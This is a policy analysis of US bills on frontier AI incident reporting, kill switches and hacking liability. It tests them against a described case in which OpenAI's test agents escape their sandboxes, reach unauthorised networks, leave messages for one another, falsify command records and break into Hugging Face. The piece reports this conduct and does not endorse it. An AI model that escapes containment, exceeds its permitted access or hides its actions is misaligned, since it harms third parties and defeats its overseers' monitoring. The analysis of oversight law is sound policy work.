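### The three texts

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft on 4 June. Its frontier provisions closely follow the laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, but it defines a critical safety incident more broadly. The definition covers unauthorised access to a model's weights, "a failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures" and loss of control of a model, whether or not the incident involves harm or deception.

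Reports would go to CAISI within 15 days. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the draft would also move CAISI out of NIST and authorise $100 million a year for it, so CAISI would have some capacity to read the reports.

Rep. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act on 25 June. His office's announcement, *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, presents the bill as a way for the government to learn when something goes wrong with the most advanced models. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to decide which models and developers could pose significant risks to national security or public safety. The bill sets no computing-power threshold, and the department would give particular weight to what the models can do.

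Moran's list of reportable activity is the longest of the three. It includes a model's attempts to evade oversight, get round safeguards or obtain unauthorised access to systems, even if they fail. It also covers several dangerous capabilities, such as materially helping people carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons, and credible attempts to steal weights. A near miss counts if serious harm was reasonably likely and only luck or an outsider prevented it. Developers would have to report within seven days and send supplements as they learned more. Commerce would have to tell congressional leaders and committee chairs about the most serious incidents within 48 hours, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026).

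Obernolte and Trahan turned the core of their draft into the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. In a press release from Trahan's office, Rep. Erin Houchin, who supports the bill, called the escape "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors". The bill cut the deadline from 15 days to 72 hours. It also dropped the trigger for failed risk-mitigation measures and brought back the state laws' triggers for catastrophic harm and for deception. Loss of control is still a trigger, even if it causes no harm.

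The FRONTIER Act would also create a public registry. To develop or run a frontier model, a large developer would have to file an annual statement with a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would publish a list of the companies that had filed. Private companies would have to identify everyone who owns 5% or more. The registry would not list incidents. From 2028, the Under Secretary would report on incidents to Congress and the President each year, but the reports would be anonymised and aggregated. The public would probably not learn which company had lost control of what, so the incidents Houchin had in mind could stay secret unless the developer disclosed them.

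A company is "large" under the bill only if it has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. A laboratory that spends billions but sells nothing would not have to register, but it would have to report incidents, which the June draft would not have required.

| | Great American AI Act draft | AI Incident Reporting Act | FRONTIER Act |
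|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of models above 10^26 operations with over $50 million in yearly revenue | Developers that Commerce designates | Any developer of a model above 10^26 operations |
| Main triggers | Unauthorised access to weights; failed risk-mitigation measures; loss of control | Attempts to evade control; theft of weights; dangerous capabilities | Unauthorised access to weights; catastrophic harm; loss of control; some deception |
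| Near misses | Not named | Yes, if serious and averted only by chance or outsiders | Not named |
| Internal deployment | Yes | Yes, except some behaviour that a test was designed to elicit | Yes, and large developers also send risk summaries every three months |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 7 days from knowledge or reasonable belief | 72 hours from facts supporting a reasonable belief |
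| Recipient | CAISI | Secretary of Commerce | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| Required contents | Date, why the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use | Description, date of discovery, known causes and failed safeguards, risks to the public; later supplements | As in the June draft, plus anything regulations add |
| Use against the developer | No express bar in the reporting section | Barred in court and in enforcement, with exceptions | No express bar |
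| Investigation | CAISI can order an extra audit of a large developer | Subpoenas and inspection of records | The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment of the largest developers |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million a day | $2 million a day | $1 million a day |
| State law | Displaces laws specifically on model development, for three years | No general preemption | Displaces duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports, with no end date |
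| Due date if the clock started on 20 July | 4 August | 27 July | 23 July |

The draft and both bills also require a developer to act faster when lives are at risk. The two Obernolte texts keep the state laws' 24-hour limit, and Moran's lets the Commerce Department set the shorter deadline.

### Where they stand in Congress

The Great American AI Act remains a draft. The House referred the AI Incident Reporting Act, H.R. 9477, to its Energy and Commerce Committee on 25 June, with Moran listed as the only sponsor (LegiScan, *Bill Texts*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, had five original cosponsors from both parties (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). In August, Rep. Suhas Subramanyam was pressing for new language on containment and for a September markup, the session at which a committee amends a bill and votes on it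 (Kelley, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Any bill not passed before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 lapses, and a member would have to introduce it again.

Other proposals overlap with these. The AI Kill Switch Act, mainly a containment bill, includes a reporting duty. In late November 2026, the press reported on two more House plans. News accounts are not enough to determine what OpenAI would have had to disclose under those plans, because under each published bill the answer depends on a few words in a definition.

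### What would happen to state law

The June draft has the broadest preemption clause. States could not enforce any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, but they could still regulate models from deployment onwards and apply their general laws. According to a document from Trahan's office, described by Roll Call (2026), the laws the draft would displace include a California law on disclosing training data, and the three state frontier laws would be "federalized". The reporting duty and the preemption would end after three years unless Congress renewed them. The preemption clause drew substantial criticism, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, which views the FRONTIER Act favourably.

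The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause covers only outside audits, incident reporting and disclosure about catastrophic risk. The sponsors intend it to override the California, New York and Illinois laws, but its wording is open to dispute. It bars states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers. California could argue that SB 53's obligations are not new, because they took effect before the bill existed. A developer would answer that barring enforcement as well as adoption would achieve little if laws already in force were exempt.

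The timing is a more practical problem. The preemption clause would apply as soon as the President signed the bill, but the Under Secretary would have 180 days to set up the system through which developers file their 72-hour reports. For up to six months, a developer might therefore not have to report an escape to either a state or the federal government. The bill also has no provision ending the preemption if a court strikes down the federal duties. A short amendment could fix both problems.

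Moran's bill leaves state reporting duties in place, so a developer might have to report the same incident to the federal government, California and New York. But the bill bars states from using the federal report to regulate the developer or take action against it.

Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that preemption should be narrow and depend on a strong federal framework, and that complying with federal rules should not protect a company from liability. The FRONTIER Act's preemption is fairly narrow because it leaves generally applicable state laws alone, so Hugging Face could still sue OpenAI under California's hacking law or for negligence. Whether the Act's reporting duty is strong enough to justify displacing state reporting duties depends largely on what "loss of control" means.

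### The Hugging Face breach under each text

This section judges the three proposals as if each had been in force in 2026, with its regulations finished and OpenAI's models covered. Coverage is uncertain under the two Obernolte texts because OpenAI has not said whether its research prototype took more than 10^26 operations to train.

OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach on 20 July and announced the breach the next day. The shortest deadline in the bills, set by the FRONTIER Act, would have expired on 23 July if counted from 20 July. By then, a report covering only the breach would have given the government very little information that wasn't already on OpenAI's website.

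Reports on the earlier events would have been far more useful. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed that agents had internet access they were not allowed to have. If that counted as a reportable incident, OpenAI would have owed a report by about 29 May under the FRONTIER Act, 2 June under Moran's bill and 10 June under the June draft. Even the latest of these deadlines fell a month before the agents entered Hugging Face. The takeover of the package service, which responders found on 5 July, would have led to a second report. The FRONTIER Act would have required it by 8 July, the day agents again reached the internet. The June draft would have allowed OpenAI until 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had cut the agents off.

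The case for counting the May escape is clearest under the June draft, because OpenAI's network controls were measures to reduce risk and they failed. The company could argue that "a model's" measures means safeguards built into the model, but that reading is strained because the same section covers internal use.

Whether the FRONTIER Act would require disclosure is less certain because the bill does not define "loss of control," and the sponsors' summary does not explain the phrase (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026). An agent that leaves its sandbox is out of control in the ordinary sense. OpenAI could reply that the phrase means losing the ability to shut the agents down, and that it always had that ability. It could also argue that the phrase covers only deployed models, because the bill's preemption clause gives "loss of control over a deployed model" as an example of a safety incident. A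 court might well conclude instead that Congress deliberately left "deployed" out of the definition, since it used the word in the preemption clause. Houchin's statement also suggests that the bill's supporters had the July escape in mind, but courts give little weight to one member's press release.

The bill may also fail to cover internal prototypes. It defines a foundation model as one "made available or used in interstate or foreign commerce", and a developer could argue that a prototype is neither. That argument looks weak for agents that broke into another company's servers, but it would be stronger for an agent that never left the developer's own network.

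Under Moran's bill, OpenAI would have relied on the exception for tests. It covers behaviour elicited solely by an evaluation designed to elicit it, if the model is not in production and the behaviour does not indicate how the model would act in deployment. The agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol would not have qualified, because that model was already on the market. For the prototype, OpenAI could argue that a hacking benchmark is designed to elicit hacking, but the instructions were to use one specified vulnerability, so the test was not designed to elicit an attack on the package service. OpenAI would also have had to show that the behaviour didn't indicate what a deployed model would do. Its finding that the public safeguards make such attacks more than a hundred times rarer would help, but it made that finding only after the breach.

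The reports would have differed in content as much as in date. Under either Obernolte text, OpenAI could have complied by giving the date, explaining in a sentence why the event qualified and stating that it involved internal use. Moran's bill would have required OpenAI to report whatever it knew about the vulnerability and the failed safeguards, including the flaw in the package service and, by July, probably the decision to run the tests without the cyber filters. Nobody could have used that report as evidence against OpenAI, although plaintiffs could still have proved the same facts from other sources.

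None of the three bills would have required OpenAI to tell Hugging Face. The Commerce Department could have relayed a warning, at least under Moran's bill, which expressly lets agencies use reports to prevent a risk to public safety. But in May nobody knew that Hugging Face would be a target, so officials could have done little more than ask OpenAI what it was doing about its network.

### How reporting rules fail, and proposed repairs

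The FRONTIER Act keeps the state laws' deception trigger, which a developer often cannot assess without an investigation, but avoids most of this problem by adding other triggers. Arnold and Llerena recommend the same approach, saying that loss of control or deception should be sufficient but not necessary to require a report. They also consider both concepts hard to define. That is a reason to add a plainer trigger that can usually be checked in a log, such as an agent reaching a system or network its developer had not authorised it to use.

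A rule can also fail because an agency never finishes it. Khan (2026) observed in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that four years after Congress passed CIRCIA, there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident, and warned that the definition of "critical safety incident" could face the same delay. Moran's bill is the most vulnerable to delay because it covers no developer until Commerce issues its thresholds. If Commerce took as long as CISA has, a law passed in early 2027 would bind nobody until the second half of 2031. The FRONTIER Act puts its triggers and threshold in the statute, so a slow Under Secretary could delay the filing system and the detailed contents but not the definition.

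Arnold and Llerena still want agencies to have some power to write rules, because the events worth reporting will change as people understand them better. The two positions are compatible if Congress sets a basic duty that applies from a fixed date and lets the agency adjust it later.

**Disclosure rules can reward companies for not testing their models.** OpenAI had an incident to report because it was testing how well its models could hack. A competitor that ran no such test might have an equally dangerous model and nothing to disclose. Moran's triggers for dangerous capabilities have this weakness because they depend on what a developer knows or reasonably believes. A developer that has never measured whether its model can help build a biological weapon would not meet that test. The summaries that the FRONTIER Act and California require every three months have the same weakness. Arnold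 and Llerena propose minimum requirements for the assessments themselves. The FRONTIER Act partly allows for this, because the Under Secretary must issue minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks, which must cover how a company assesses its models. Arnold and Llerena also suggest letting companies combine and anonymise some reports, so that the company that looks hardest for problems does not end up with the worst public record.

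**Thresholds.** The FRONTIER Act would worsen the weakness of the computing-power threshold over time, because the Under Secretary may raise the figure of 10^26 operations but not lower it. The Under Secretary must consider advances in the efficiency of algorithms, but these are mainly a reason to lower the figure. Moran's capability thresholds avoid this problem but would cause the delay already described. Congress could combine the two approaches by starting with 10^26 operations and letting Commerce add models below that threshold if they perform well enough on specified tests.

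**Speed against detail.** Arnold and Llerena propose a simple first notice when a fuller report would interfere with stopping an incident, and a full report once the incident is over or when officials ask for it. Moran's bill comes closest to this because it requires supplements. The FRONTIER Act allows a developer to amend its report but does not require it.

Arnold and Llerena also suggest that many events, including ones like the Hugging Face breach, may not need rapid reporting. That seems too relaxed given the later break-in on OpenAI's own network. If officials had received even a two-sentence report in May, they could have asked whether the company should restart its tests in July.

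They favour periodic reports for unreleased models, and cite METR's argument that a regular schedule removes the pressure to rush an assessment just before a release. Such reports would show officials, before any model escapes, what a company's most capable models can do. But a company that filed a quarterly summary at the end of June would not have had to file another until the end of September, so periodic reports can supplement incident reports but not replace them.

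Someone also has to be able to check what the company wrote. Arnold and Llerena would give officials investigative powers because they expect that officials often won't know which details they need until after a serious event. Moran's bill would allow subpoenas for anything relevant to whether a developer complied with the reporting duty, which in practice would include most facts about an incident. The FRONTIER Act has no subpoena power, but after a critical safety incident the Under Secretary could order one of the largest developers to undergo an extra assessment by a licensed outside organisation with access to its records and staff. After the July incident, such an assessment might have shown who approved the restart, but a smaller developer that had the same kind of escape would face no equivalent inquiry.

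## Judging the bills that would require containment

A duty to report might have led officials to question OpenAI before July 2026, but it would not have made the company's test environment safer or stopped a test. Three bills introduced between July and September deal more directly with control over AI agents: the AI Kill Switch Act, the Stop Rogue AI Act and Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act. None would clearly have prevented the Hugging Face breach. The Kill Switch Act comes closest, but its exclusion for tests might have applied to the breach.

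### Prescribing measures, setting results and ordering a stop

A containment law can prescribe measures, such as a ban on connecting test systems to the internet. Inspectors can check compliance fairly easily, but the regulator has to know in advance which measures work and revise the list as models improve. OpenAI might have been complying with a simple ban when its agents got out in July, because they did so indirectly, through the shared package service.

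A law can instead set a result, for instance that no agent may reach a system its developer has not authorised it to use. The developer chooses the method, so the rule goes out of date more slowly. The regulator then has to judge whether the method will work, preferably before an agent escapes. Some dangerous industries use a safety case for this, in which the operator argues from evidence that its system is safe enough and the regulator assesses the argument. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that governments consider using them to assess compliance with future AI rules. The regulator would need staff who can find flaws in an argument written by people who know the system much better than they do.

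OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, supports requiring structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward). The company treats full safety cases as an aspiration because it expects they will be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

A law can also let an official order a company to stop an AI agent. This approach needs the least technical detail in the statute, but the regulator has to do the most when a danger arises. Officials have to learn of the danger in time to stop it, identify the company responsible and decide quickly on incomplete evidence. The company also needs a reliable way to stop the agent.

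### The AI Kill Switch Act

Reps. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, the sponsor of the AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on 23 July. Its drafters probably did not have an escape from a developer's own test in mind, because the copy on Lieu's website has a printing date of 13 July, eight days before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible for the breach. Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* nevertheless presented the bill as an answer to the breach.

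**Coverage.** The bill applies to a company that runs a covered AI system, offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A system is covered if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at current US cloud prices. If an Nvidia H100 chip rents for $2 an hour and performs about 1.4 × 10^18 useful operations an hour, $100 million buys roughly 7 × 10^25 operations, somewhat below the 10^26 threshold in the state laws. As computing gets cheaper, a system could fall below the $100 million threshold without becoming less dangerous. CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security, would update the definitions every year and could correct for this.

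OpenAI probably meets the revenue test. It is less certain whether the prototype that supplied most of the July agents qualifies, because OpenAI has not published its training cost. The prototype was about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report on the company's safeguards.

**The switch.** CISA would have to require covered companies to maintain the technical ability to:

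- stop a model from producing output;
- end users' access to it;
- suspend accounts or patterns of use that pose a risk;
- shut the system down.

The company decides how to achieve these results. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026) adds that the bill would establish a graduated response, in which regulators could slow a model before shutting it down. The bill's text is weaker, since CISA only has to consider requiring companies to be able to respond in stages.

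The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to take proportionate action, up to a full shutdown, but must first determine that a covered incident "has occurred" and consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. A model's being dangerous would not be enough, so the power is narrower than Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) suggested when it described a power over models that the government "deems too dangerous".

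A company that receives an order must preserve the model's weights and telemetry, the technical records of what the model did. It must also notify users and operators where practicable and confirm that it has complied. CISA then verifies compliance through an audit, an inspection or a similar review. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider and 60 days to go to the federal appeals court in Washington. Asking the Secretary to reconsider does not suspend the order. Because the duty to preserve records begins with the order, the bill would not stop a developer from routinely deleting logs before then.

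The company must also report a covered incident within 15 days of learning of it. Penalties can reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violations of the emergency provisions.

**The exclusion for tests.** The bill defines four kinds of covered incident:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut a system down;
- unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
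- a system's concealment of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- loss of control, meaning that a system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

None of these counts if it happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". The bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, so the government could argue that the exclusion ended when the agents left their sandboxes. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and a benchmark like ExploitGym fits the ordinary meaning of the phrase. OpenAI could plausibly argue that the whole breach was excluded, which would mean no report and no order. The sponsors could fix this by ending the exclusion when a model reaches a system outside the test.

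The government would have a better case over the escapes in May. According to OpenAI's August report, the first agents to leave messages for one another that month were in training runs. It is not clear that training counts as testing. OpenAI could still argue that its agents were pursuing their assigned goals, though by forbidden means.

### Who could have ordered a stop, and when

The table shows what an order could have achieved at each stage if the bill had been in force all year and the exclusion had not applied.

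| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI knew | What officials could have known | What an order could have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | One team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission | Possibly nothing until OpenAI's report, due about 10 June | Halted the runs a month before the breach |
| 27 June | On-call staff had traced suspicious scanning to an ExploitGym run and let it continue | Possibly nothing until a report due on 12 July | Ended the run before the package service crashed |
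| 5–7 July | Responders had found the takeover of the package service, made repairs and resumed tests | Possibly nothing until a report due on 20 July | Delayed the restart |
| 11–13 July | Nobody had noticed the intrusion into Hugging Face | That somebody's agents were attacking Hugging Face | Nothing, because nobody knew which company to order |
| 19–20 July | Staff had received an alert, then found the link to Hugging Face | Whatever OpenAI told them | Stopped agents on OpenAI's own network |

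A shutdown order would have been most useful while the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems. But even if Hugging Face had called Homeland Security immediately, officials would not have known whom to contact next.

The power could therefore have prevented the breach only if officials had used it earlier, on information from OpenAI. OpenAI's on-call staff had better information on 27 June than any official would have had, and they advised that the run didn't need to stop. OpenAI could already stop the run, so a duty to maintain a switch would have changed nothing that day. An official might well have deferred to the on-call staff, but one who had also read a report on the May escapes could have seen a pattern that the staff may not have known about.

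An order on 20 July would have come a week too late for Hugging Face, and OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running that day anyway. The bill's audit could still have been useful, because staff had reported by 23 July that every job using the prototype's family of models was shut down, but OpenAI later found another version and shut it down on 29 July. Under an order to stop the whole family, the company's confirmation on 23 July would have been wrong. The maximum penalty for six days would be $120 million, although the bill excuses minor violations that a company corrects within 30 days.

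Congress could let the Secretary act on a credible risk of an incident, before one occurs. The bill already uses that standard for the staged measures that CISA must consider. The change would have made an order in June or early July easier to justify. It would also make mistaken shutdowns more likely, and these can be harmful when hospitals or banks depend on a model. Politico reports that foreign governments were already uneasy about Washington's apparent control over the American models they use.

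In August, Lieu urged Congress to pass the AI Kill Switch bill before the end of the year (CNBC, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). Like the disclosure bills, it will lapse on 3 January 2027 if Congress has not passed it by then.

### The Stop Rogue AI Act

Reps. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, announced the introduction of this bill on 9 September. It would direct NIST to write standards for finding, identifying and controlling AI agents. According to *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2026), the standards would explain how an organisation can keep a continuous inventory of the agents on its systems, verify who built and operates each one, monitor agents in real time and revoke an agent's access at any moment.

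Sabin (2026) adds in *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* that the standards would cover tamper-proof logs of what agents do. NIST would have a year after enactment to write the standards. They would be voluntary for most organisations, but the bill would push federal contractors bidding for new work to meet them.

The bill addresses the real problem that a company may not know which agents its employees and suppliers are running on its network. OpenAI had a different problem in July. It had started the agents itself, so an inventory would have listed them as authorised participants in a test. Real-time monitoring and tamper-proof logs would have been more useful, because the agents went well outside their limits and some falsified records of their commands.

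But the standards are for organisations that deploy agents, and a developer's own benchmark run may not count as deployment. OpenAI's status as a federal contractor might not bring such a run under the bill, because the bill's requirements concern how contractors and agencies buy and deploy agents. NIST could close much of this gap by stating that the standards also apply to agents in training and testing.

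The standards would probably not have protected Hugging Face either. An inventory of a company's own agents does not include intruders, and these intruders used real users' stolen credentials. Some of the bill's supporters also have a commercial interest in it. Infoblox, which sells services for managing internet domain names, praised the bill's preference for discovery standards built on the domain name system.

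### Senator Warner's bills

Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the AI AGENT Act in the Senate on 21 July, the day OpenAI announced its role in the breach. According to Sabin, it directs the FTC to create independent bodies to vet companies that sell agents. The June discussion draft of the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) is less demanding because the FTC "may recognize" such bodies but does not have to.

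The draft covers consumer agents, such as one that shops or manages accounts for its user on a platform with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers. The platforms would have to let these agents in on fair terms. In return, the agents' providers would have to register with the FTC and take reasonable measures to ensure that their agents protect users' data, act with ordinary care and keep real-time records. A recognised body could certify a provider against published standards and reassess it periodically. Certification would create a presumption that the provider complies, which the FTC could rebut. A certifying body could not get most of its revenue from a single provider or platform.

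None of this would have affected the July agents. They were not acting for a consumer, and Hugging Face, a platform mainly for developers, probably has well under 50 million US customers. The FTC could remove a provider from its register, but that would only block the provider's agents from an official access route that the July agents never used. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the bill leaves open how to deal with agents that exceed their authority, and how much requiring platforms to admit agents would increase attackers' opportunities to get in.

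A second Warner bill, the Secure AI Development Act, sounds more relevant. It would "establish a mandatory secure testing environment" for the most advanced models before deployment, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026). The summary does not make clear whether developers would have to secure the places where they test or send models through a secure facility before release. A requirement to secure test sites would be the most direct answer to the July escape in any of these bills. A requirement to use a secure facility before release might not cover a prototype that OpenAI never planned to release.

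### What OpenAI now does, and what a statute would add

OpenAI has tightened its containment considerably since July without any new law. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and public release. As 日本時事新聞 summarises the document, the company now:

- trains frontier models without an internet connection, behind several layers of isolation that its own strongest models keep trying to break;
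- monitors all frontier model activity in research, and stops a job automatically if it detects that a model has reached the internet;
- requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage.

OpenAI can also stop any research job from one place. Its *Control Room* describes a system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also stops output if the system itself fails. The system works on the infrastructure that runs the models, so researchers don't each have to build in a way to stop their jobs.

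The automatic stop is the measure most likely to have prevented the breach. If it had been working on 8 July, it would have ended the run when agents reached the internet, three days before they entered Hugging Face's servers. None of the three bills expressly requires it.

A fast shutdown switch is less useful if staff are slow to use it. On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run found a gap in the network controls and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, monitoring caught this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job was not stopped for two and a half hours. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) had set out a stricter procedure in August, under which staff are expected to pause an activity if they cannot rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes of a highest-priority alert.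 If that procedure applied to the September alert, staff missed the limit by about two hours and the company faced no penalty. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

Isolation also matters less once employees start using a model for real work. The model can then reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code, and OpenAI relies more on monitoring and on the model's own behaviour. A law that regulated only sandboxes would not cover this stage, while a power to stop a model would still apply.

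**Coverage.** OpenAI's promises do not bind its competitors, and the company estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the monitored activity. A statute could remove the financial advantage of skipping monitoring. The Kill Switch Act would do so only in part, because it covers only companies above a revenue threshold, and Meta might dispute how much of its advertising revenue comes "from" its AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to go further and require developers, the companies that host and deploy models, and even users to secure the systems they control.

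**Verification.** The 35-second figure comes from OpenAI itself, and the September accord lets the companies choose their auditors. Under the Kill Switch Act, CISA could investigate and issue subpoenas at any time, but it would be required to verify a shutdown only after ordering one. A switch's first official test might therefore come in an emergency. Congress could require a yearly drill in which an inspector picks a running job, orders it stopped and times the shutdown.

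OpenAI can relax any of these measures if they become too expensive or a competitor pulls ahead. A statute would make it illegal to drop the measures it required. But a statute that copied OpenAI's current design in detail could soon be out of date, since the company is already trying to cut the 35 seconds to zero. Congress could avoid this by requiring the ability to stop a model and leaving the time limit to CISA, which the Kill Switch Act would require to renew its shutdown rules every year.

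## Disclosure duties compared with hacking liability

Some officials would rather rely on liability than on rules like those in the reporting and containment bills. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is making AI's creators "liable for what they build and generate", as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, several senators argued that civil and criminal liability would give AI companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

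Liability for hacking is a poor substitute for a duty to report because the two apply at different times, require different proof and produce different information.

| | Duty to report | Hacking liability under the CFAA |
|---|---|---|
| When it arises | When a company learns of a defined event, or has good reason to believe that one occurred | When someone breaks into a computer, though nothing follows unless somebody brings a case |
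| Mental state | None; a company can miss a deadline by mistake and still be in breach | Intent to gain access or, for one offence, to cause damage |
| Harm | Depends on how the law defines an incident | None for the offence of obtaining information; victims who sue must show damage or loss |
| Information that results | Dates and a short description, or causes and failed safeguards if the law asks for them | Internal messages, logs and testimony, often years later |
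| Who sees it | Usually one agency, in confidence | Investigators and the parties; the public if the case reaches open court |
| Who enforces | CISA, the Commerce Department or a state, depending on the law | The Justice Department, and victims through civil suits |
| Near misses | Covered by Representative Moran's bill, excluded by CIRCIA | No offence unless somebody intended a break-in |

### What the CFAA leaves out

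The CFAA does not require anyone to disclose a break-in or contain an agent. It defines offences, sets penalties, assigns investigators and lets some victims sue. The only reports it has ever required were from the Attorney General and the Treasury Secretary, who for three years after a 1994 amendment had to tell Congress about their investigations under subsection (a)(5).

A developer can therefore run a hacking agent on a badly isolated network without violating the Act, as long as the agent stays off other people's computers. If the agent breaks into one, the Act doesn't require the developer to report it. Attempted hacking is also a crime, but an attempt requires intent, so an accidental escape that doesn't lead to a break-in is outside the Act.

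A prosecution can still uncover facts that a reporting rule would miss. A grand jury could demand the messages showing who approved OpenAI's restart on 7 July, and none of the reporting bills would routinely require the company to hand those over. But criminal cases take years, and engineers at other companies need to know about a flaw in a package service within days. A defendant who pleads guilty may also never have to explain in detail what happened.

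### The September hearing

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, chaired the Senate homeland security subcommittee's 30 September hearing on attacks by AI agents. He had already sent OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, 16 questions about the Hugging Face breach and called the company's test "reckless", according to the privacy association IAPP. Altman declined to attend. OpenAI said it had received the invitation only the Friday before and had held dozens of meetings with members of Congress in recent weeks (Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026)).

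Some witnesses wanted developers to disclose more. Chris Painter, METR's president, called for more public information about incidents (Krishnan, 2026, in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who runs the AI Futures Project, wanted Congress to make developers show their incident logs to third parties (LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*). Hawley and the law professor Paul Ohm wanted developers to face more liability.

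These aims can conflict. Johnson quotes Ohm as saying at the hearing that if "OpenAI employee" replaced "AI agent" in the published accounts of the breach, they would read like "a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt". The comparison is partly literal, because courts generally admit a company's published statements as evidence against it.

A CFAA case depends on what people intended, but OpenAI's reports describe what the agents did and include little about intent. There may be innocent reasons for the omission, although a defence lawyer who expected a prosecution would also have wanted to leave those details out.

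OpenAI's openness brought it a lawsuit from a nonprofit, a subpoena from Alabama's attorney general and Hawley's inquiry within about ten weeks of its announcement. A competitor that found a similar escape in its logs in October would have known what happened to OpenAI when deciding whether to disclose. The White House task force's demand that month for immediate disclosure did little to change the incentives. It threatened companies with unspecified consequences for delay (Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*) but announced no protection for those that complied.

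Silence is also risky, which limits the pressure to say less. Hugging Face had called in law enforcement and might eventually have traced the attack without OpenAI's help. Customers and investors would probably forgive an escape more readily than a cover-up.

### Who can refuse to answer

The Fifth Amendment's protection against self-incrimination covers people but not corporations. The Supreme Court decided this in *Hale v. Henkel* (1906), after an officer of a company under antitrust investigation refused to produce its papers. The Court reasoned that because a state creates a corporation, it keeps the right to investigate whether the corporation has abused its powers. Congress can therefore require OpenAI to report facts that might help convict the company.

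OpenAI's employees do have the privilege against self-incrimination. An engineer who was on call on 27 June could refuse to testify about why the test run continued if the answer might be incriminating, but could not withhold the company's records. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that a man who ran two small companies had to surrender their records even if doing so incriminated him. Prosecutors could use the records but could not tell the jury that he had personally handed them over.

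A company can't avoid a reporting duty by assigning the report to someone who then invokes the Fifth Amendment privilege. In *United States v. Kordel* (1970), the Court said that a corporation answering the government's written questions must appoint somebody who can answer without risk of self-incrimination. The company's report would then cover everything the logs show, but might include little about what the most important witnesses were thinking.

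Attorney-client privilege gives companies more practical protection. It covers what employees tell the company's lawyers during an internal investigation, though not the underlying facts. A developer that expects to be sued has a reason to put its lawyers in charge of the investigation and keep their analysis private, even though that analysis may be the most useful document for other developers.

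### Protecting the report

Lawmakers can reduce the conflict by limiting how the government and plaintiffs may use a report. CIRCIA, whose reporting duties await a final rule, does this in several ways:

- nobody may use the report, or drafts written solely to prepare it, as evidence in court;
- regulators may not base an enforcement action on information they got only from the report, unless they accept such reports in place of their own;
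- nobody can sue a company merely for having submitted one;
- freedom of information laws do not reach it.

A company that ignores CISA until it receives a subpoena loses much of this protection, because CISA may pass what it learns from the subpoena to prosecutors and regulators.

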